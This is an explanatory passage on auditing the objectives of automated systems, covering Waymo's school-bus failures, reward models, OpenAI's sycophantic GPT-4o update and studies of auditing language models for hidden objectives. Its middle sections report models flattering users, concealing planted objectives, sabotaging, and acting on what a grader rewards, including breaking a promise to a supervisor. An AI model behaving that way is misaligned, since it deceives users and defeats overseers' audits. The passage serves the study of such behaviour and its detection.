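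Waymo updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. Five of the violations in Austin's letter came after 5 November, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the update. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A test that short could easily miss an error that happens once in several hundred encounters. Cameras recorded more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

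The January incident involved a different failure. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report on it by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules. The car stopped and asked Waymo's remote staff whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. Sending this difficult case to a person made the outcome worse, because an agent in Michigan answered "No" and the car drove past the bus.

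On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Nobody has yet established that the objective caused the incidents as a whole.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The rule of three also works for time. If no events occur in T weeks, the rate is probably no higher than 3/T a week. March to November includes about 20 school weeks, so the rate would probably be at most 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in Austin's letter. This assumes that the cars met as many buses as before and that every violation led to a citation. An auditor could check both assumptions against the district's footage and Waymo's trip records.

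### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

By mid-January, Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses, 24 of them to Waymo. Neither number is a rate, so they don't show who is safer. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement from Waymo's chief safety officer that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that he also expressed confidence that they are safer around school buses than human drivers.

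To test that claim, an auditor needs the number of violations per school bus encounter for both Waymo and human drivers, on the same streets and at the same times of day. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall filing doesn't include the figures.

Austin's police pointed out that about 98 per cent of people who received one citation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with these people is unfair to Waymo, because one piece of software drives its whole fleet and meets far more buses than any one person does. A fine may change one driver's behaviour, but a software fault remains in every car until engineers fix it, and a single fix can then remove it from all of them.

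The choice of baseline can also decide the result. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 to under 6 miles an hour and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That comparison starts when the child appeared, but a careful driver might already have slowed down on seeing children and a double-parked car. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools at busy times.

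### Removing or restricting a better system

If Waymo's crash figures are right, taking its cars off the road would cause injuries and possibly deaths, because many of its passengers would travel in cars driven by people instead. Over enough miles, that could easily do more harm than the school bus error. A regulator who looked only at the videos would miss this, since nobody can film the crashes that Waymo's cars avoided.

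The argument depends partly on how dangerous the flaw is. By the rule of three, 24 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as one in eight. The true rate is almost certainly much lower, because a rate of one in eight would have meant hundreds of collisions among the other 7,000 or so violations, which Austin would certainly have noticed. But 24 passes without a collision are still weak evidence of safety, especially as children were visible in seven of the 22 recordings described in The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

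There were also options short of removal. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Counting only school days, those hours make up about a quarter of the week. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company could also have put safety drivers in its cars, as the safety researcher Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

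In the invented example, if the operator returns the group to the old method and keeps the new system for everyone else, errors fall to 2,030, compared with 2,300 for the new system alone and 5,000 for the old method alone. This works only if the operator can identify the group in advance, which is easy when the risk follows a school timetable.

A pause in school hours might still have done more harm than good. Some passengers would have switched to cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January, only one was driverless. Whether a pause would have helped depends on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers commit this violation per encounter with a school bus, and only Waymo can supply the rate for its cars. A regulator could reasonably restrict the cars during school hours only, until Waymo produces that figure.

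A later recall filing published by NHTSA (2026) concerns Waymo cars that mishandled construction zones on freeways, possibly because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes.

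## Auditing objectives learned from human feedback

It is unclear from Waymo's recall filing whether engineers wrote the cars' priorities by hand or the software learned them. A chatbot's objective is certainly learned in large part, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. The learned part is the reward model, a neural network, often with billions of parameters, that is trained on people's judgements of answers. An auditor therefore has no formula to read and can only test how the model scores answers.

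### From comparisons to a score

To collect the judgements, a developer shows people a question with two answers and asks which is better. The reward model takes a question Q and an answer R and gives a single number, r(Q, R). Developers usually assume that

P(people prefer R₁ to R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(Q, R₁) − r(Q, R₂)))

which has the same form as the formula for fitting a substitute score to a feed. For each comparison, the training software calculates the log loss on people's actual choice. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the total loss as small as possible.

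Only differences between the scores of answers to the same question matter, because adding 10 to all of those scores would leave the probabilities unchanged. An auditor should therefore compare those answers with each other and not interpret a score of 4 on its own.

According to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), what counts as "better" comes from guidelines that developers write and paid raters interpret. These guidelines are the closest thing to a written objective, so an auditor should ask for them and for a sample of the raters' comparisons.

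### From a score to a chatbot

The developer next trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this process approximates:

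π(R | Q) = π₀(R | Q) × e^(β r(Q, R)) / Z

Here π₀ is the probability of an answer before training, π is the probability afterwards, β sets how strongly training follows the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula shows how a mild preference among raters can become a near-constant habit in a chatbot. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. A reward model with no other information about the answers would learn to score those with lists about 0.64 higher. If the chatbot starts out using lists in half its answers, training with β at 1 raises that share to 65.5 per cent, matching the rate at which people chose them. With β at 5, the share rises to 96 per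 cent, even though raters preferred the answer without a list about a third of the time.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The auditor has no separate model to test, but can rearrange the training formula to recover an implied reward. Apart from a scale factor and a constant that depends on the question, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. The auditor therefore needs access to both versions of the chatbot.

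### The GPT-4o update

Developers also combine several reward signals, so the weight given to each one matters, as it does in a feed. OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

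OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, a problem of time horizon. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

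Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over the testers' impressions.

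The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the update had added to training. A model trained to earn approval should earn more of it, whether or not its answers are better. An auditor who compared the reward signals with the launch measures would have noticed the overlap and asked for a measure that was not also a reward signal. For example, the auditor could ask the model the same question twice, once as a user who has stated a wrong opinion and once as a user who hasn't, and check whether the answer changes.

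OpenAI added instructions to the prompt that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, then restored the earlier version over about 24 hours. It promised to include tests for flattery in its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users try new models early and to announce even small updates. Neither account gives the weights on the signals, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

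### Tracing a verbal habit to one reward

A year later, OpenAI published a more precise diagnosis of a less serious fault in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent and the use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Staff counted these words only because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins.

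The cause became clearer with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many as other responses. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with those words higher.

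The comparison narrowed the search to one signal among many. It doesn't prove that the reward responded to the words themselves, since answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. An auditor with training records could make the same kind of comparison for a more serious habit.

OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. The company's explanation includes a feedback loop in which its models' own answers, including some that mentioned goblins, became training material for later models. An auditor who finds that a reward covers only 2.5 per cent of responses should therefore test the rest too.

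OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and learned the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex not to mention goblins.

### Matched pairs

An auditor can test whether a reward model responds to a feature by having it score two answers that differ only in that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any general effect of rewriting was present in both. They also asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority view.

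Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 40 per cent of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed in more than 50 per cent, which is worse than chance. The models' strongest preference was for lists, which they favoured in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people also liked lists, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15 per cent. Without the human judgements, an auditor would have identified the preference for lists as the worst fault and overlooked vagueness.

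On average, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The auditor can also calculate such correlations on ordinary answers, which is quicker than making matched pairs. But long answers also tend to contain more lists and more information, so it is harder to tell their effects apart. The auditor can use correlations to choose which feature to test, then use matched pairs to check whether the feature itself changes the score.

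*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a widely used ranking. The test used many school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average), and the same right answer padded to about 480 words. Padding doesn't make an answer less correct, so a sound reward model should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often with or without padding. The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

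They also tested expressions of doubt. When a right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the confident one higher. Training a chatbot on these scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

Someone with access to a reward model's internal states can go further. Fein and colleagues subtracted the average internal state for concise answers from the average for padded ones, which gave a direction p associated with padding. They then removed that direction from each answer's internal state h before the model calculated the score:

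h′ = h − (p · h)p

where p has length 1. This reduced the biases for length, doubt and the order of answers without much effect on overall accuracy. It did not work well for flattery, or for a preference they discovered for the writing styles of particular language models.

A correction can also move the problem elsewhere. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines a common fix that subtracts a penalty from the score for each word or word fragment. The chatbot no longer gains from writing at length, so training pushes it towards other features that go with high scores. After any such fix, an auditor should rerun every matched-pair test on the chatbot's new answers, since the old ones may not contain the new fault.

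### Listing extremes and comparing models

Matched pairs only test features that somebody has thought of. An auditor can look for others by listing the outputs with the highest and lowest scores. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (A token is a word or fragment of a word, and each model's vocabulary contains between 128,000 and 256,000 of them.) In one model, variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" scored highest, while "blacks" scored near the bottom, among words for murderers and rapists.

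To find out whether people shared such judgements, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million pairwise comparisons that visitors to a website had made among more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. "Black people" came about 203rd in the visitors' ranking and 6,591st on average in the models'. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against offensive answers may have taught the models to give a lower score to any mention of certain groups. The visitors were not a representative sample, and a one-word answer lacks the context that would show whether a mention is hostile. Still, a gap of more than 6,000 places is a good reason for an auditor to test the group's name in full sentences.

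The reward models also differed from one another in their rankings. On average, two models ordered about 78 per cent of pairs the same way (a rank correlation of 0.55), while models and people agreed on about 65 per cent (0.29). All ten models came from the same public leaderboard, nine of them from its top twenty, so auditors can infer little from a good benchmark score about which values a model has learned.

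Comparing models can reveal where a preference came from. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, but built one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues found the same difference in Gemma and Llama before any reward training, and again in reward models they trained themselves. Training on more preference data did not easily remove it. An auditor who examined only the human judgements would miss this influence, so auditors should also request evidence about the model that the developer started from.

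Language models can help suggest features too. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generated explanations for the scores given to 50 pairs of answers and discarded the explanations that failed a test on altered answers. It grouped the rest into six suspected biases, including favouring redundant detail and prestigious language. Retraining based on these suspected biases made three reward models more resistant to such cues, which suggests that at least some of the biases were real.

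### Searching for a hidden objective

A reward model only provides the training signal, so the auditor also has to examine the trained chatbot. Researchers test methods for this by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), the planted objective was to exploit flaws in the reward. The researchers planted it partly by training a language model on documents describing the behaviour, then trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned.

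Four teams investigated without knowing what the objective was, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues note that the team that failed had only query access. The other teams could read the training data and make the model continue raw text or write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained not to disclose its objective when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in these unfamiliar roles.

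Four teams are too few to rank the techniques, and none could repeat the exercise once it knew the answer. Anthropic therefore built automated auditors, language models with investigative tools, which can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent, which tended to fix on its first idea, found the same hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. When software ran many agents and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The most useful tools searched the training data by meaning and inspected the model's internal states. Anthropic had developed the agent on this same exercise, so its success rate elsewhere could be lower.

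Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, widened the test to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained each into four models by different methods. An automated auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
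|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering the model's internal states to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Reading summaries from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

The last three tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same techniques gave it no advantage over ordinary conversation, partly because the auditor seldom used them well. An ordinary chat window doesn't offer these functions, so a regulator would have to request them.

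Access to internal states helped much less here than in the earlier exercise. It raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and been only mildly trained against confessing. On models trained more strongly against confessing, it made the auditor slightly worse on average. The "honesty" tool often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on those faults. Depending on how the model had been trained, the auditor's average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest kind to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and been penalised for confessing.

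A human working with an automated auditor did better on an easier task. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that the pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, because an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

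### Planted and accidental objectives

These percentages don't measure the chance of finding a real flaw that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small, readable part of a model, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that developed gradually from many influences. The auditors also usually knew there was something to find and could stop once they had a convincing answer, whereas in a real audit there may be several faults or none.

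The goblins are a useful comparison because nobody planted them. OpenAI had the model, the training data and the reward signals, and nobody was hiding anything. The company still took months after first counting the word to find the cause, even though any user could see the habit. A tendency to give slightly worse advice to one group of users would be much harder to notice, since each user sees only their own answers.

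### Why a flawless reward model is not enough

Even if a reward model passed every test and always scored the better answer higher, the chatbot trained with it could still have learned to pursue something else. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, whatever produced it, so two systems that behave identically in training get identical rewards even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

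*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The reward measured exactly what the designers wanted, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. The designers could find out what it had learned only by moving the coin.

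A chatbot might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. While a perfect grader is checking its answers, this looks the same as doing what the developer intended. In one test, a model in training was asked for a random odd number but also saw stray text indicating that the grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4.

To measure this tendency, Højmark and colleagues train two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain feature of computer code, and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the two. The measure is

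grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader likes it − rate when the grader dislikes it

If the first copy uses the feature in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 70 points. A model might adopt a feature just from having read about it often, but that would affect both copies, which is why using two opposed authorities matters.

The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the models' response to the other authorities changed little. In a separate check, a model trained to cheat on its tasks had a gap of 86 points. The same model without that training had a gap of 33, so an auditor needs a comparison model to interpret a given gap.

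The result also held for honesty. In one test, a model had promised its supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. Late in training, whether it kept the promise depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded, much more than it had early in training. A high score on an honesty test may therefore show only that the model has recognised a test of honesty. To check, the auditor needs permission to retrain copies of the model and access to versions saved during training as well as the finished one.

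## Reporting a flaw, correcting it and checking again

An audit helps only once the operator corrects the flaw it found, whether engineers wrote the objective or a model learned it. The operator's engineers need to know what to change, and its lawyers may deny that anything is wrong. The auditor therefore has to describe each flaw precisely enough for the engineers to find it and for another auditor to check it.

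### What a finding must contain

Suppose the operator of the invented feed, which has 45 million users, raises the comment weight from 3 to 5. In a randomised test with 360,000 people in each group, 10 per cent of people on the old weight and 10.2 per cent on the new one say the feed makes them feel worse. The auditor's finding would have six parts.

| Part | Entry for the invented feed |
|---|---|
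| Purpose relied on | The operator's own statement that the feed shows posts readers find worthwhile |
| Part of the objective at fault | The comment weight, raised from 3 to 5 |
| Who is affected, and by how much | About 90,000 more users feel worse, with separate figures by age and language |
| Uncertainty | A 95 per cent confidence interval of 27,000 to 153,000 users |
| Rival explanations excluded | Chance (the interval excludes zero), a programming fault (recomputed scores match the logs) and other changes (only the weight differed) |
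| Test that another auditor can repeat | The same question, put to new random groups on each weight after three months |

The auditor should quote the system's stated purpose and date the quotation, because an operator under pressure may redefine what its system is for. The auditor should also list the explanations that have not been ruled out. This test shows that the higher weight made people feel worse, but not whether quarrels were the reason. An engineer who assumed they were might filter out quarrels and leave the real cause in place.

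### When a small flaw matters

Every large system has flaws, and an operator can reasonably ask which ones are worth fixing. The answer depends on how many people a flaw affects, how much each of them loses, whether anyone can make good the loss, and how long the flaw lasts. A rough measure combines all four:

lasting loss = n × L × (1 − r) × t

Here n is the number of people affected each year, L is the average loss to each, r is the share of that loss the operator can remedy, and t is the number of years before correction. A hypothetical health insurer has two flaws to compare.

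| | Overcharging | Missed care |
|---|---|---|
| People affected each year | 2,000,000 | 400 |
| Loss to each | €3 | €6,000 |
| Share the insurer can make good | 90% | None |
| Time before correction | 3 months | 5 years |
| Lasting loss | €150,000 | €12 million |

The missed care affects one five-thousandth as many people but does 80 times as much lasting damage. Customers notice a wrong bill and complain, but patients rarely learn that they were passed over because of a score. In practice, the time taken to correct a fault also varies greatly. The US lung score's fault lasted less than seven months, while the UK liver score still had its five-year cap more than seven years after its launch.

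The value of €6,000 for missed care is a judgement, so the auditor should also try other values. At €600, the missed care would still cost eight times as much as the overcharging. The total also doesn't show how the loss is spread across patients. If the insurer misses the same 400 patients every year, each of them loses €30,000, and the auditor should report that figure next to the total. The auditor and the regulator should agree on what counts as serious before they see the results, or the operator will argue for a threshold just above whatever the audit finds.

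### Choosing a remedy

The remedy has to suit the fault, and each kind can introduce a new error.

| Remedy | Fault it suits | New error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| New target | The old target was a poor proxy | The new target has gaps of its own, as diagnoses do for people who rarely see a doctor |
| New weight | Sensible components in the wrong proportion | Other components gain influence that nobody has tested |
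| Added limit | The system gains at the expense of something unprotected | The limit blocks harmless cases, or the problem moves just outside it |
| Human appeal | Errors are rare and hard to define in advance | People who don't know about the decision get no help |
| Suspension | Severe, irreversible harm with no quick fix | The errors of the old method return |

Operators often prefer appeals because appeals leave the system unchanged. The system in the earlier example makes 320 errors among the 1,000 members of one group. If one in ten of the people wronged appealed and reviewers corrected 60 per cent of those cases, appeals would fix about 19 errors. Appeals are useful as a safety net and a source of evidence, but they cannot repair an objective that produces errors this often.

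Changing a weight is quick, but it can hurt people who had nothing to do with the original complaint. If the feed's operator lowers the comment weight back to 3, posts from a support group whose members write long comments but rarely press "like" will drop in the ranking along with the quarrels. Before the change, the auditor should look for such groups by scoring a sample of recent posts with both weights and examining those that drop furthest.

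Correcting a formula does not help the people who already missed out because of the flaw. The operator can run the new version on past cases, identify the people whose results would have been different, and offer them what they missed. This is easy if they missed a refund or a place on a care programme, but impossible if they missed a liver that has since gone to another patient.

Showing that a correction worked can take more data than finding the flaw did. Suppose the regulator wants the operator to show that at most half the original effect remains, an increase of no more than 0.1 percentage points. Even if the fix has completely removed the effect, the operator needs about 1.44 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this, four times as many as in the first test. With a retest of the original size, the operator could easily find "no significant difference"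 even if much of the harm continued.

### What published audits leave out

The first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act had few of these elements. In *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Chapman (2025) compared how auditors checked the Act's rules on recommender systems. The Act doesn't define the "main parameters" that platforms must explain, or the "plain and intelligible language" they must use. Snap told its auditor that main parameters were the primary factors determining a recommender's output, while TikTok told its auditor that they were "broad categories of signals". X and Google gave no definition. In Facebook's audit, Ernst & Young noted that many obligations required the company to supply its own legal interpretation, benchmark or definition.

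An operator that writes the definition also decides what counts as passing. TikTok's categories were information about the user, the content and the user's interactions. A platform could describe all three accurately without revealing that viewing time counts for more than a user's request to see less of something. The European Commission objected to that weighting in TikTok's feed in 2026. TikTok's auditor also had the company evaluate its own settings against its internal benchmarks, according to *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's version of Chapman's analysis with tables of each auditor's methods.

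The tests varied as much as the definitions. Google's auditor changed YouTube's settings and compared the recommendations before and after, which Chapman considers the most robust approach. Facebook's auditor appears to have worked mainly from documents and a sample change to a recommender. X's auditor cut back its planned tests because the experts it needed were unavailable. Chapman found little discussion of the platforms' own data, such as formula weights or user surveys. Auditors in later rounds have had time to improve on this.

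A detailed standard does not guarantee a useful audit either. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the DNA evidence fits one explanation, such as that the suspect contributed to the sample, than another. Laboratories must audit the software before using it in criminal cases, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out how. The standard's developers wanted these audits to establish which kinds of sample the software can and cannot handle.

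Jin and colleagues examined five audit reports, totalling more than 280 pages, from four laboratories that used the same product. All five could pass as compliant with the standard, yet no laboratory called a failure it observed unacceptable or used failures to identify kinds of sample on which it should not use the software. Maryland's state police laboratory reported false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". The laboratory had never written down what it expected, so no result could have counted as a failure.

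The audits also tended to test the software without its users. An analyst has to tell the program how many people contributed to a sample. In one New York City audit, analysts underestimated that number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of the false negatives occurred in such cases. Two other laboratories gave the program the true number, which no analyst knows in a real case. The small number of tests was another weakness. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures, and even 17 correct results would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in six for such mixtures.

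This evidence is limited because only five reports were public, out of about a hundred that Jin and colleagues estimate exist. Three of the five predate the standard, only one claims to comply with it, and the researchers chose the most lenient reading of its requirements. The reports show what the standard allows, which may be worse than what most laboratories do. But the consequences can be serious, because one federal court counted compliance with standards in favour of admitting the software's results. Other courts have excluded results for samples outside the range a laboratory had tested, so a clearly written limit can protect a defendant.

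The fault lay largely in verbs such as "address" and "consider", because a laboratory can consider the effect of a wrong number of contributors without measuring it. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who does each task, the minimum they must do, and the intermediate steps. In an audit of an objective, this would mean replacing "the operator shall consider effects on minority groups" with "the auditor shall measure the error rate in each listed group, on at least 300 cases, against a limit fixed beforehand".

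New York City's law on automated hiring tools has a gap at an earlier stage. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that companies have substantial discretion over whether their tools fall under the law. If a company publishes no audit, an outsider can't easily tell whether it broke the law or decided that the law didn't apply. Other research they cite found that an audit could satisfy the law and still assess bias incompletely.

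### Numerical targets and independent challenge

A US settlement with Meta avoids several of these faults. Advertisers on Facebook choose an eligible audience, and Meta's software decides who within it sees each advertisement. In 2022, the US Department of Justice sued Meta, alleging that this software discriminated in delivering housing advertisements, and settled the case at the same time. Meta agreed to build a system that brings the make-up of the people who see an advertisement closer to that of the eligible audience. The settlement also provided for numerical targets, an independent reviewer to check whether Meta met them, and court oversight.

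In an invented case, women make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience for an advertisement and 62 per cent of the people who see it, a gap of 12 percentage points. If the target is a gap of no more than 10 points in nine out of ten advertisements, this one counts as a failure, and two reviewers with the same data would agree. But the target still allows one advertisement in ten to exceed the 10-point limit by any amount, and the same landlords or neighbourhoods might account for most of the failures. Measurements for race also rely on estimates, which can be wrong. The settlement adds a limit to the software's objective without requiring anyone to ask whether the rest of that objective serves people looking for a home.

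Banks have worked with a broader system since 2011. Three US regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the guidance reproduced in full in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance recommends that a bank start by clearly stating a model's purpose, keep an inventory of its models, compare their outputs with real outcomes, and monitor them after launch. It also recommends "effective challenge", a critical review by people with the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. Few of the auditors of recommenders or DNA software had the power to get those systems changed.

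The bank rules define a model's materiality by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on it. This is sensible for protecting a bank, but it doesn't measure lasting loss to the people affected. A flaw that denies loans to 400 good applicants might have little effect on a portfolio of millions. An auditor who acts for the public should calculate both materiality and lasting loss.

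The new version also has less legal force than its reputation suggests. The Federal Reserve says that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and a booklet on model risk from the examiners' handbook.

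Two exclusions matter for auditing objectives. The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), though KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on both. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A bank could therefore validate the models that predict default and profit without validating the hand-set formula that combines their predictions, even though that formula may contain the objective.

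### EU action on recommender design

The European Commission has gone further than any of these arrangements by objecting to what a feed rewards. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) sets out the stages of the Commission's enforcement under that Act. The Commission can request information, open a formal investigation, issue preliminary findings and then make a final decision, which can impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover and order changes. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision.

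In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026) reports the Commission's view that users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. The Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram in July. Its suggested remedies included making recommendations less focused on engagement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*.

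Meta answered that it had introduced accounts that protect teenagers and let parents limit their screen time. But Duffy (2026), in *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*, cites an evaluation by researchers at two American universities, who judged that 66 per cent of Instagram's youth safety tools either did not work or were too hard for a young person to find. Meta replied that one criticised feature, the time reminder, worked as intended because it left the decision to the user. An auditor would call this a dispute about purpose, since a reminder can work as intended and still fail to reduce the time a child spends on the app at night.

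The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, dated 6 November 2026, is the closest the Commission has come to a finding about an objective. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's preliminary view that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit choices, so pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on users' stated preferences, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly.

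By the six-part standard, this finding identifies the faulty component and suggests a remedy. The public notice does not say how many users enter such "rabbit holes" or how much worse they feel, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the problem. The main remedy could also create a new error. Many people watch without liking or commenting, and without viewing time the system would have little data on them. It might recommend whatever is popular, or give more weight to likes, which users can also give to harmful videos. TikTok could test this by removing viewing time as a signal for a random group of users and measuring how often they receive long runs of similar videos.

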